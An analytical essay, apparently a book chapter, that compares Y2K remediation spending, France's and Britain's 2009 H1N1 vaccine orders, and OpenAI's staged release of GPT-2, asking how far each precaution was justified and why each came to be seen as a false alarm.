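The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to compare countries fairly by dividing each country's 1999 Y2K spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough proxy for its number of computers. The table lists the results alongside Gartner's forecasts.

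| Country | Organisations expected to have a mission-critical failure | 1999 spending per telephone line |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 15% | $318 |
| United States | 15% | $195 |
| Italy | 33% | $97 |
| Venezuela | 50% | $38 |
| Bulgaria | 50% | $2 |

Thomas uses the American, Italian and Venezuelan figures to argue that countries more dependent on computers generally spent more on repairs. Per line, Italy spent about half as much as the United States, but the figures cover only 1999, and the Americans had started much earlier. If the total US bill was $100bn, it comes to about $580 per line, six times the Italian figure for 1999. Italy had also spent something before 1999, so the United States probably spent between two and six times as much per line overall.

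Thomas also argues that the countries that spent less came to no harm because early starters had made the work much cheaper. In 1996, repairing a line of code on a company's mainframe cost $1 to $2, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, it fell to a few cents because programmers developed tools that found and fixed most faults automatically. Suppliers had also corrected products they sold worldwide. By 1999, engineers knew that serious faults in embedded systems occurred in only a few situations, so countries that started late did not have to search everywhere.

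One of Quiggin's two answers was that this contradicted the original warnings, which held that somebody had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. A software tool in America cannot inspect a lift in Milan. This is a fair criticism of the warnings, but a manufacturer that tests one model of lift can tell every owner of that model whether it is safe.

His other answer was that if starting late was so much cheaper, Australia should have done the same. This is harder to dismiss, since Australia is a small part of the world economy and could have used other countries' tools. But not every country could have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools. His answer also implies that the repairs made elsewhere were useful, so the outcome in a country that benefited from them cannot show what would have happened if nobody had made any.

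The record of what went wrong is also incomplete. The US senators found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported many. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said in the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* (2000) that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Underreporting could have hidden many minor faults, but not a national power cut or the collapse of a banking system.

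The comparison shows that a country could get by with much less repair work than the United States, Britain and Australia did. Italy largely confined its work to critical systems, and most experts thought it was doing too little even there. But the comparison cannot show that the bug was harmless, because every country with many computers made some repairs. Together with the faults that engineers found in testing, this suggests that repairing critical systems was justified but trying to make everything compliant was not.

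### Which repairs were worth making

A survey at Cambridge University points the same way, and has the advantage of being published before anyone knew the outcome. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson 1999), finished on 11 December 1999, reported what the university found when it checked the systems in its 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher there who sat on its Y2K committee, thought the university resembled a large collection of small and medium-sized businesses, since it included laboratories, offices and the equivalent of several hotels.

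Most of the faulty systems only needed their dates reset in January. The university replaced a few others, including two building entry systems and three burglar alarms. Anderson concluded that none of the faults found so far would have had a serious effect, even if everyone had ignored them until the new year. If an electronic door had failed, a locksmith could have fitted an ordinary lock in half an hour.

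Anderson thought most of the effort had been wasted. Much of it went into writing to suppliers, whose lawyers sent back letters that promised nothing. Hundreds of British hospitals wrote to the same manufacturers with the same questions, and one university department used the exercise to ask for a new microwave oven. He concluded that the average small business owner, who was doing nothing about the bug, was behaving rationally.

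Anderson's survey provides less evidence about large companies. The university's most expensive equipment was safe partly because manufacturers had already supplied repairs, and Anderson still worried that a bank might fail to fix its central systems in time and have no workaround. He had also changed his mind as evidence came in. In 1996, the thought of chaos helped persuade him to buy a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well. In July 1998, he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%. By December 1999, the well had broken and he had not repaired it.

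The estimates for embedded systems changed even more. The US senators reported that in late 1998 and early 1999 experts had expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. A factory with 1,000 chips would have 20 to 30 faults at the earlier rate, while 99 out of 100 such factories would have none at the later rate.

Checking embedded systems in 1998 was therefore insurance that mostly turned out to be unneeded, provided the early estimate was an honest reading of the evidence. Some later demands were false alarms. Thomas says certain suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to buy upgrades. The repairs to card terminals and supermarket tills did avert harm.

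The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Thomas accepts that consultants, suppliers and headline writers exaggerated the threat, and that computer systems turned out to depend on each other less than people had feared. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that the repairs mattered for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. He still objects to the advice given to everyone else. He sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no such systems, but it was told to check everything, including the microwave ovens.

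People still disagree about how much of the Y2K money was wasted. Quiggin says most of it, and he may be right, but nobody has separated the spending on critical systems from the rest. Large banks and manufacturers had enormous amounts of old code to repair. Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar to house the consultants working on General Motors' European operations alone. If such companies account for most of the spending, less was wasted than the stories about microwaves suggest.

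### How quickly opinion turned

By mid-January 2000, Goodwin was already reporting that commentators doubted whether there had ever been a real problem and that university professors were accusing software suppliers of exaggerating it for profit. That year, the publisher CMP Media surveyed 1,750 IT professionals and consumers, and 63% said Y2K had been mostly hype.

That answer is less damning than it looks, since someone could think the publicity was mostly hype and still want the banks to fix their computers. The survey also included IT professionals, so ignorance of the repairs can't fully explain the answer. The view lasted until at least 2003. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories from October of that year that mentioned Y2K, and more than 100 referred either to an unfounded scare or to the boom and slump in equipment sales that it caused.

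Phillimore and Davison (2002) noted in *A precautionary tale* how little discussion there had been of whether the money spent on Y2K repairs had been well spent. The usual response, they said, was that it had been worth it to be on the safe side. They saw Y2K as an example of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should act against a possible danger before they are certain how serious it is. They were surprised that the companies and governments leading the repairs had followed this principle, because the same groups routinely opposed precautions against environmental dangers such as global warming.

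Quiggin's account of blame may explain part of this difference. A company that ignored the bug would have suffered the breakdown itself, on a date everyone knew in advance, and its customers would have known whom to sue. Little of this is true of a company that adds to global warming. Quiggin also thought that precaution should not mean trying to eliminate a risk, and that governments could have repaired the critical systems and monitored the rest.

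Thomas is more worried about the lesson people have drawn since. He says they often cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings, including those about climate change.

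## How Europe's 2009 H1N1 vaccine contracts came to be seen as waste

Unneeded vaccine sits in a warehouse until it expires, so it is much easier to count than unneeded Y2K repairs, which programmers made alongside necessary ones on computers that kept working. By December 2010, France had destroyed more than 10 million expired doses of the H1N1 vaccine it had bought the year before, and it still held almost 10 million that would expire by the following October. These figures come from *Rapport d'information* (Milon, 2011), a French Senate report on an investigation by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office.

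### Contracts written for bird flu

Governments had prepared for a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu rather than H1N1. After H5N1 emerged as a new strain in late 2003, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that another pandemic was likely. In French simulations, an H5N1 pandemic killed between 91,000 and 210,000 people in France.

Manufacturers can start making a pandemic vaccine only after scientists have isolated the strain, and production then takes four to six months. A country that waited for a pandemic before ordering might find that other countries had already bought everything. France therefore signed advance contracts in 2005 with Sanofi Pasteur and Novartis. Britain signed its own in July 2007 with GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Baxter, as *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review of the British response, explains. Once the WHO declared a pandemic, Britain could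 order between 30 million and 132 million doses, the upper figure being enough to give everyone in the country two.

The new H1N1 strain appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, and early reports from Mexico suggested it killed a high proportion of the people it infected. On 11 May British ministers agreed to buy enough vaccine for 45% of the population. Three days later the health secretary told parliament that the government intended to buy enough for everyone. The WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June, and on 17 June ministers confirmed the larger order.

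The French health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, moved at about the same speed. Between 14 May and 5 June her office sent letters of intent to four manufacturers, and on 3 July the prime minister settled on 94 million doses. Planners expected a quarter of the population to refuse the vaccine, so this allowed two doses for each of the remaining 47 million people.

Most of the assumptions behind these orders turned out to be wrong. The illness was mild for most people, and many older people already had some immunity. Trials in October showed that one dose was enough for most people, so half of the French order would have been surplus even if all 47 million people had come forward. By the end of November, only about a million people in France had received the vaccine.

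### What France paid for

France placed firm orders worth €712m, then cancelled 50 million doses and received about 44 million. It used 5.9 million of these to vaccinate 5.36 million people, or 8.5% of the population. It gave about 12 million to the WHO for poorer countries, lost about 2.7 million, and left most of the rest to expire.

France paid €382.7m for the vaccine, including €48.5m to compensate the manufacturers for cancelled doses. At the average price it paid per dose, the doses people received were worth about €45m.

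Cancelling the 50 million doses saved France €329.3m, the difference between the original €712m and the €382.7m it ended up paying. Milon's report mistakenly treats the €382.7m as the value of the cancelled orders and says the saving is that amount minus the compensation, which would be €334.2m. The manufacturers therefore received about 13% of the price of the cancelled doses in compensation. Bachelot had put it at 16%, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Bachelot présente la note* (2010).

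In the same article, she put the total cost of the vaccination campaign at €490m to €510m. By September 2010 her ministry's health directorate had raised its estimate to €547.7m, and the auditors' total was much higher.

| Cost in € millions | Health directorate | Auditors, low estimate | Auditors, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 295.5 | 382.7 | 382.7 |
| Rest of the vaccination campaign | 216.8 | 219.8 | 291.2 |
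| Other prevention | 35.4 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| **Total** | **547.7** | **684.7** | **756.1** |

Much of the gap between the auditors' total and the health directorate's comes from the €87.2m of vaccine that France gave away. The auditors counted it because France would not have bought it without the pandemic, while the health directorate left it out. The auditors also included face masks for civil servants and expected higher payments to the doctors and nurses who gave the injections. Neither total includes the drugs and masks that France had stockpiled earlier and used in 2009.

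The auditors' approach better measures what the pandemic cost France, but it does not measure waste, since donated vaccine may have protected people elsewhere. Their total comes to between €128 and €141 per person vaccinated. Milon gives "more than €110", which matches the low total without the donated doses.

Even the auditors' high estimate was only about half of the €1.5bn the government had expected to spend in the autumn of 2009. The campaign still became a scandal, probably because the public compared its cost with the number of people vaccinated rather than with the budget.

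The vaccination centres added to the impression of waste. The government had built a network large enough for three quarters of the population. Few people came at first, long queues formed in late November, and by 20 December the centres again had far more capacity than they needed. Some local authorities hired staff for the centres on six-month contracts that the state had agreed to pay for. They arrived in December or January, and the centres closed on 30 January. The government did not let family doctors vaccinate patients in their own surgeries until 12 January, by which time the epidemic was over.

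### The clauses that France did not get

France's orders contained no conditions and no right to renegotiate. Rolande Ruellan, who headed the chamber of the Cour des comptes that examined them, explained the circumstances to members of parliament in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 12* (2010). Only a few companies could make so much vaccine so quickly, and only GSK promised 50 million doses. The companies warned that they would not guarantee supplies to anyone who ordered after a certain date. Ruellan said that states were competing for suppliers, the reverse of normal procurement.

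The ministry maintained that the manufacturers had refused any arrangement to reduce the orders. The auditors doubted this because they found no written evidence that France had seriously asked. The head of Baxter's French business also told them that several countries had agreed to buy a minimum quantity from the company and could order more if the pandemic became severe. Milon was more sympathetic to the ministry. He thought the manufacturers had dictated almost identical terms to every country whose contracts the Senate could learn about, except Spain.

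Britain's experience partly supports both sides. In 2009 Baxter agreed to give Britain a *break clause*, a contract term that lets the buyer cancel part of an order, but GSK refused. France had ordered no more than four million doses from Baxter and eventually received 50,000, so a break clause with Baxter would have made almost no difference. A break clause with GSK would have mattered to France, but GSK had already refused one to another large customer.

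The lack of break clauses also cost France less than critics suggest, because it still managed to cancel more than half of its order. France would probably have paid some compensation even with a break clause, since such clauses in British government contracts usually require the buyer to cover the supplier's reasonable costs.

The delay in cancelling was more expensive. The European Medicines Agency approved the one-dose schedule on 20 November, but France did not cancel any doses until early January. The ministry said it had wanted to be ready for a second wave and to secure the deliveries already under way. The auditors replied that France could have cancelled 65 million doses, 15 million more than it did, and still had a comfortable reserve. At the average price, and with compensation at the same rate, those 15 million doses cost about €100m, twice the compensation France paid.

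None of this makes the original contracts good. When France signed them, it could not know that the manufacturers would let it cancel so cheaply. If ministers want their decision to buy vaccine judged by what they knew at the time, the contracts should be judged the same way, and they left France liable for €712m however the pandemic developed.

### Britain's £1.2bn and the 65,000 deaths

Hine's review puts Britain's spending at £1.24bn, which covers much more than the vaccine. More than half, £655m, went on preparations, including antiviral drugs and face masks that Britain kept for a future pandemic. The response cost £587m. About £505m of that went on medicines, which includes antiviral drugs, vaccine and the cost of giving the vaccine in England. The breakdown has no separate price for the vaccine.

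Britain ordered 90 million doses of Pandemrix, GSK's vaccine. The last 30 million were a precaution against a shortage, because every manufacturer was producing less vaccine than expected. In April 2010 GSK agreed that Britain had to take only about 35 million, even though the contract had no break clause.

In July 2009 the British government told hospitals and other services to be ready for a pandemic that could kill 65,000 people. England's chief medical officer explained to journalists that this was a planning figure, not a prediction, but many people still took it as a prediction. They compared it with the 457 people the pandemic was known to have killed in Britain by 18 March 2010.

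The government was partly to blame. It called the figure a "reasonable worst case", which sounds fairly likely. The modellers had chosen a pessimistic value for each input, such as how many people would fall ill and how many of those would die, and then combined them. If three independent inputs each have a one in ten chance of being that bad, the chance of all three being that bad is one in 1,000. Hine recommended that the government reconsider the term.

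The 65,000 figure also cannot explain the size of the vaccine order, because ministers had confirmed the order a month before the figure came out. Hine found other weaknesses in how they decided. They made their initial decision on 11 May, before officials had set out all the options. The scientific advice on how many people to cover dated from 2007 and concerned a stockpile against bird flu. Nobody asked the government's behavioural scientists how many people were likely to accept the vaccine.

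Hine nevertheless called the overall response "proportionate and effective" and did not criticise the size of the order. Some of the people she interviewed thought that a smaller order would almost certainly have been enough, and that Britain could have bought more later. She replied that this ignored the intense pressure there would have been to supply everyone if the virus had become severe. That was a fair point, because every other country would have wanted more vaccine at the same time. However, the health ministers of the four UK nations had commissioned her review, and she set out to learn lessons, not to second-guess decisions.

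### The accusations against the WHO

Other critics questioned whether the pandemic had been real and asked who had gained from declaring it. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, led an inquiry for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. In his June 2010 report, he accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money, frightening people without good reason and keeping too much secret.

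The same month, the medical journal BMJ published an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter. They reported that scientists who helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had received money from Roche and GSK, which sold such drugs, and that the WHO had not disclosed this. The WHO was also withholding the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring the pandemic. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions.

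Undisclosed payments are a good reason to check advice more carefully, but they don't show that the advice was wrong. The French auditors found that France's own expert advisers had formally complied with the rules on declaring their interests, although some declarations were out of date and the influenza committee's file was not put together until January 2010. The auditors did not investigate whether those interests had affected the advice.

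Critics also accused the WHO of loosening its definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one over a mild virus. Until early May 2009, a page on the WHO's website had described a pandemic as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses. The WHO then removed those words. It replied to critics that the page had never been its formal definition. The six phases of its official alert scale depended on how the virus was spreading, not on how many people it killed.

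The definition mattered because the British contracts came into force when the WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June. But by then both governments already planned to buy vaccine for most of their populations. British ministers had announced that they would cover everyone, and France had sent its letters of intent.

The critics were right that a scale based only on a virus's spread is a poor guide to how strongly a country should respond. The French auditors agreed and recommended that France stop tying its plan to the WHO's phases.

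Harvey Fineberg, whose list of obstacles to prevention appeared earlier, chaired the committee of outside experts that reviewed the WHO's performance. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions, but it criticised the WHO for having no good way to measure a pandemic's severity and for keeping its advisers' names secret. Sceptics had some reason to be cautious about the findings because the WHO had set up the review, but the committee made many of the same criticisms they did.

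Later research made it much harder to argue that the pandemic was invented. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but most people who die of influenza are never tested for it. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year, with a plausible range of 151,700 to 575,400. Most were under 65, whereas seasonal influenza mainly kills older people.

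The British and French counts, 457 and 342 deaths, are probably too low for the same reason. Britain tested so much that it probably missed a smaller share of deaths than the world as a whole, but even at the worldwide rate its total would be about 7,000. The pandemic was worse than critics claimed but far milder than the one governments had prepared for.

Vaccination cannot explain much of that difference in France, where fewer than 10% of people were vaccinated. It may have saved some lives, but most of the doses France ordered were insurance that turned out not to be needed. The *preparedness paradox* in the strict sense explains little of the French case, because people who thought most of the vaccine had prevented nothing were right.

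### The harm that the vaccine did

In June 2010 Bachelot told a parliamentary inquiry that safety monitoring had confirmed that the vaccines' benefits outweighed their risks (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 49*, 2010). Two months later, doctors in Sweden and Finland reported that some children and teenagers given Pandemrix had later developed narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day.

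Later studies confirmed the link. In Finland, researchers attributed about one case to the vaccine for every 16,000 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19, or about 63 per million. In England, Elizabeth Miller and colleagues estimated about one case for every 55,000 doses given to children, or about 18 per million doses.

The risk was small and came only from doses that were given, not from the unused doses that caused the scandal. It should still be weighed against the benefit, which was also small for a healthy child facing a mild virus. The official verdicts came early. Bachelot gave her evidence before anyone had reported the problem, and Hine published in July.

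France's contracts made the state responsible for harm from the vaccine unless the manufacturer was at fault. In October 2010, Ruellan told the Assemblée nationale it was fortunate that no serious accident had followed the vaccinations.

The US government had also accepted liability in its swine flu campaign of 1976, because insurers would not cover the manufacturers. Officials suspended it after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Fineberg wrote a study of the campaign with the political scientist Richard Neustadt in 1978. They criticised officials for committing themselves early to more than they had to, by treating the decision to make the vaccine and the decision to give it to the whole country as one.

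European governments repeated part of this mistake in 2009. They had to reserve vaccine in May or June because of the queue, but they did not need to decide then how much to take. Unlike the 1976 virus, which never spread beyond Fort Dix, the 2009 virus spread around the world.

### Which criticisms concern the decision to prepare

Bachelot defended the purchase by comparing it to car insurance. She told the Assemblée nationale that nobody who insures a car in January regrets in December not having had an accident. Hine accepted the same argument for Britain. The argument is a good answer to the criticism that buying vaccine was foolish because the virus turned out to be mild.

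The *cost-loss rule* gives a rough idea of how likely a pandemic had to be to justify the spending. Suppose that society values each life saved at €1m, and that the vaccine would have arrived in time to prevent a quarter of the 91,000 deaths in the mildest French bird flu simulation. The vaccine would then have been worth almost €23bn in such a pandemic. A 7% chance of one would have justified the whole €1.5bn budget, and a chance of just over 3% would have justified the €712m of vaccine.

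It is much less clear that the chance was that high in the summer of 2009. Bachelot said that her ministry knew very early that H1N1 was far less dangerous than H5N1. She feared that H1N1 would mutate, and scientists could not say how likely that was. The calculation also leaves out any harm from the vaccine. Even so, the decision to buy a large amount of vaccine looks reasonable, and the complaint that it prevented nothing does not count against it.

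The insurance argument doesn't determine how much vaccine to buy. The French auditors thought a smaller order, for people at high risk, would have let France choose between competing suppliers. Milon was not convinced, because countries that ordered less had to accept the same terms. The case against assuming that 75% of people would want the vaccine is stronger, because Britain did not ask its own experts about uptake and France built a network of vaccination centres around that figure.

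The argument also does not excuse a bad policy. A government can be right to buy vaccine and still pay too much for it. Ruellan said that France did not negotiate on price, although GSK was charging €7 a dose, €6 of it for an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. The firm orders, the late cancellation and the overstaffed centres were also failures of purchasing and organisation. Ministers could have avoided at least some of them without giving up any protection.

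The complaints about the WHO's secrecy and its alert scale concern the quality of the advice governments received, so they would have been justified even if the virus had killed millions.

In public, these complaints tended to merge into one claim, that governments had panicked and wasted the money. Bachelot told the inquiry she worried about the damage this had done to the standing of scientific experts, whose help the government would need again in the next emergency.

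## The withheld release of GPT-2 and its later reputation

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 cost taxpayers nothing and delayed the model's full release by nine months. It was a tiny precaution compared with a national vaccine order, but many people came to see it as a panic too. In one way it is easier to judge than the other two cases, because OpenAI later released the full model, whereas nobody could undo the Y2K repairs to find out what would have happened without them.

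### What OpenAI wrote in February 2019

GPT-2 is a *language model*, a program that learns to predict the next word in a piece of text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more by predicting one word after another. OpenAI's researchers gave it two sentences about scientists who had found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and it continued the story with a Dr Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz, a natural fountain and unicorns with four horns.

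OpenAI's blog post *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) listed four ways people might misuse a model like GPT-2: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Because of these risks, OpenAI published only a much smaller version of the model.

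The post made modest claims. It introduced the four harms with the words "We can also imagine" and gave no date or probability for any of them. It said that GPT-2 often needed several tries to produce a good sample and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could build the same model. OpenAI hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

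Headlines called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's post. But the headlines had some basis. OpenAI described the samples as being of "unprecedented quality" and withheld the model because it feared misuse. The post qualified these concerns, but anyone who looked only at the decision to withhold the model would reasonably conclude that OpenAI thought GPT-2 was dangerous.

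### How the company decided

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of the decision, drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, told him that staff spent much of 2018 trying out the model and did not know what to make of it. Some people urged Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, Cameron used his laptop in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. He sent the results to colleagues, who became more worried.

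OpenAI had other motives besides fear of misuse. Cameron said that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". He expected AI to improve quickly and thought researchers should start changing their publishing habits early, even if it looked like a joke at the time. OpenAI also wanted to shape the discussion before competitors published. In January 2019, researchers at Google had mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use of a similar model.

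The original post supports Cameron's later account of the unpopular decision, which could otherwise be suspected of hindsight. The post says that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with the question of what to publish. But Cameron also recalls that in April 2019, two months after the announcement, a colleague alarmed him by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about releasing the larger versions.

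### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI turned the partial release into a *staged release*, publishing successively larger versions while it watched for misuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the values that training adjusts) in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Its early posts gave slightly lower figures for the smaller versions. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described what the company and four outside research groups had learned by then.

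GPT-2's text was good enough to fool people. Two researchers at Cornell University gave three versions of the model the opening of a real New York Times article, had each write 20 continuations, and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, about the same as real articles from the newspaper. Readers who noticed factual errors often explained them away because the story sounded plausible. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute in California, trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could then produce text consistent with each ideology.

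A follow-up study at Cornell, which did not hand-pick the models' outputs, found a smaller difference between the 774-million-parameter version and the full model than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. So by releasing the 774-million version in August, OpenAI had made available most of what it had initially withheld.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy. It would have been less useful in practice than this figure suggests, because GPT-2 had written half of the test passages. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It would catch 95 of the 100, but it would also wrongly flag 495 posts written by people. Accuracy fell below roughly 90% for passages shorter than about 70 words, which would include a lot of spam. Solaiman and colleagues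 did not treat detection as a solution, and expected websites to rely more on other clues, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums where people had organised disinformation or abuse in the past. Some people there discussed how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical knowledge, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI saw only a few explicit plans and nobody sharing malicious code on any clear scale. It thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted the discussion.

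Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not learn from forums what governments or organised criminals were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI was also checking its own warning, but it had no obvious reason to hide misuse that would have proved it right. Most likely, GPT-2 could write convincing fake news, but hardly anyone wanted to use it for that.

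### What the critics objected to

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had briefed journalists before other scientists could try the model, and it was raising money and moving away from being a non-profit. Other researchers could not see what was new. One commented sarcastically, "So it's dangerous now," after noting that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

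Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly warn that its program has a dangerous new ability without also claiming a breakthrough. A sincere warning would therefore have drawn the same accusation, so the accusation is weak evidence of bad faith. According to Cameron, OpenAI did want attention, but partly for the question of what researchers should publish. That is a more respectable aim than advertising a product, although the announcement served both purposes.

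A more substantial complaint was that OpenAI had made its research harder to check. Scientists normally share a model so that others can confirm the results and find flaws. Only four outside groups had partnerships to study the larger versions of GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because defenders would have no defence ready when somebody hostile built one. Another researcher doubted this, arguing that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced a defence against nuclear weapons. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a compromise in which a neutral board would choose who receives early access and outsiders would audit the model between stages of its release.

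Critics also said that withholding the model was futile. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. His prediction nearly came true in 2019.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Zellers's team announces Grover, a similar model that writes fake news, and gives the largest version to researchers who ask |
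| June | 355 million | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, says he has copied the full GPT-2 and plans to publish it |
| August | 774 million | Two graduate students at Brown University publish a copy with 1.5 billion parameters |
| September | 774 million | The software company Salesforce publishes a model with 1.6 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

Leahy spent about 200 hours on his copy, which was much worse than the original. Google gave him about $43,000 worth of computing power for free. It also gave the Brown students about $500,000 worth, but one of them told Shevlane that they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. He thought Google wanted to show off its chips, which at the time made it much easier to train models of this size.

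Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious person could download something comparable to the full GPT-2. Several companies followed OpenAI's lead, including AI21, an Israeli firm that thought the fears about fake news were exaggerated but held back its own model out of respect for colleagues. But the secrecy also encouraged some of the copying. Zellers's team and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own models after failing to get the access they needed. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, said others wanted to prove the company wrong.

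### The defence that it was a rehearsal

Leahy never published his copy. Clark called him and explained in more detail how people might misuse GPT-2, which moved Leahy but did not persuade him. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher did not think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, but argued that before anyone built a dangerous model, researchers needed to get used to holding back models they were unsure about. Leahy changed his mind immediately because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the new norm.

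The best argument for OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 is that it was practice for later precautions. If the model was nearly harmless, OpenAI could practise with little sacrifice, and mistakes would not matter much. By the cost-loss rule, the delay could be worthwhile even if it prevented no misuse in 2019, provided that the practice improved later precautions.

But an employer who runs a fire drill tells the staff that it is a drill. OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment, but it gave the risk of misuse as its reason, so people judged the decision by how dangerous GPT-2 was. Those who concluded that it was not dangerous had no reason to credit OpenAI with a successful rehearsal. Defending the decision as a rehearsal also ignores the credibility that OpenAI may have lost.

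The rehearsal did have some effect. In early 2020 Microsoft announced a model more than ten times the size of GPT-2 but did not publish it, a decision Cameron attributed to worries about generated text. OpenAI chose a different method for GPT-3, the successor it announced that year. It kept the model on its own computers and sold access, so it could watch how customers used the model and cut off those who broke the rules. Selling access also met the company's need for revenue. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that some experts still recommended staged release, and that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days into an attempted staged release.

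### What Clark thought five years later

Clark reconsidered the episode in 2024, after he had left for Anthropic, another AI company. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that every harm on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He also wrote that the harms had so far been less serious than he expected, and that the most disruptive use of language models, publishing low-quality material to make money online, was not on the list.

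He thought that OpenAI had imagined the wrong culprits. Its staff had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had that much skill and money. Misuse spread only after companies had built products that anyone could use, such as ChatGPT. Solaiman and colleagues had already written in November 2019 that simple interfaces could let unskilled people misuse language models, and that nobody could predict exactly when. OpenAI had not mentioned this in its February post, so it seems to have learned something from the nine months of monitoring.

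Clark also regretted making claims without enough evidence. OpenAI had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. His strongest doubt was whether anyone could have controlled the technology for long. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 in 2024, after doubling both figures to be safe. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, estimated that a comparable model cost around $20 to train in 2024.

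Clark is somewhat credible because he was criticising his own work. But his assessment of the harms is a participant's judgement from June 2024, and he gives no figures for spam, propaganda or fraud. He also used the episode to argue against some proposed AI rules, such as licences for developers, that could have affected his employer.

### What kind of quiet outcome it was

The staged release probably did not avert much harm. If it had been preventing a surge of fake news, the surge should have come soon after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. According to Clark, the misuse came years later and mostly involved other systems. OpenAI hoped that the delay had also given the public time to become more sceptical of what they read, which could have reduced the harm after release, but it did not measure whether this happened.

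OpenAI had reasonable evidence that people could misuse programs like GPT-2, since its staff had seen the fake news the model wrote, and the Cornell ratings later supported their judgment. It had much less evidence that anyone would do so soon. The post gave no date, but Clark says that he and his colleagues regarded the harms as imminent, and withholding a model that others could copy within months would have made little sense unless the danger was close. The warning about the technology was therefore premature, while the implied warning about 2019 was closer to a false alarm.

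Most people heard these as a single warning, which helps explain why GPT-2 became a byword for hype. Suppose that in early 2019 somebody thought it 60% likely that people would eventually misuse language models on a large scale, with only a 10% chance that such misuse, if it happened, would start within nine months. After nine months without it, her estimate should have fallen to about 57%. If she had instead expected any real threat to appear by November, it should have fallen to zero. OpenAI had not given a timetable, so the public had to guess, and the dramatic step of withholding the model suggested a short one.

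People also had an obvious moment to judge OpenAI when it released the full model and reported hardly any misuse, which looked like an admission that it had been wrong. The later harms built up gradually and involved products with other names, so there was no similar moment to reconsider. Someone who receives a machine-written scam has no reason to think of a 2019 blog post or revise their opinion of OpenAI.

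This is only slightly unfair to OpenAI. A forecaster who gives no date can wait indefinitely to be proved right, and it was not especially hard to foresee that cheaper writing would lead to more spam. The date also matters more for a precaution than for a forecast, because a nine-month delay can do little about misuse that begins years later, when the same program costs a few hundred dollars to build. If OpenAI had written in February 2019 that it expected serious misuse in several years, from programs that were much easier to use, its forecast would look good today, but it would also have had far less reason to withhold GPT-2.

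## What false alarms do to later warnings and budgets

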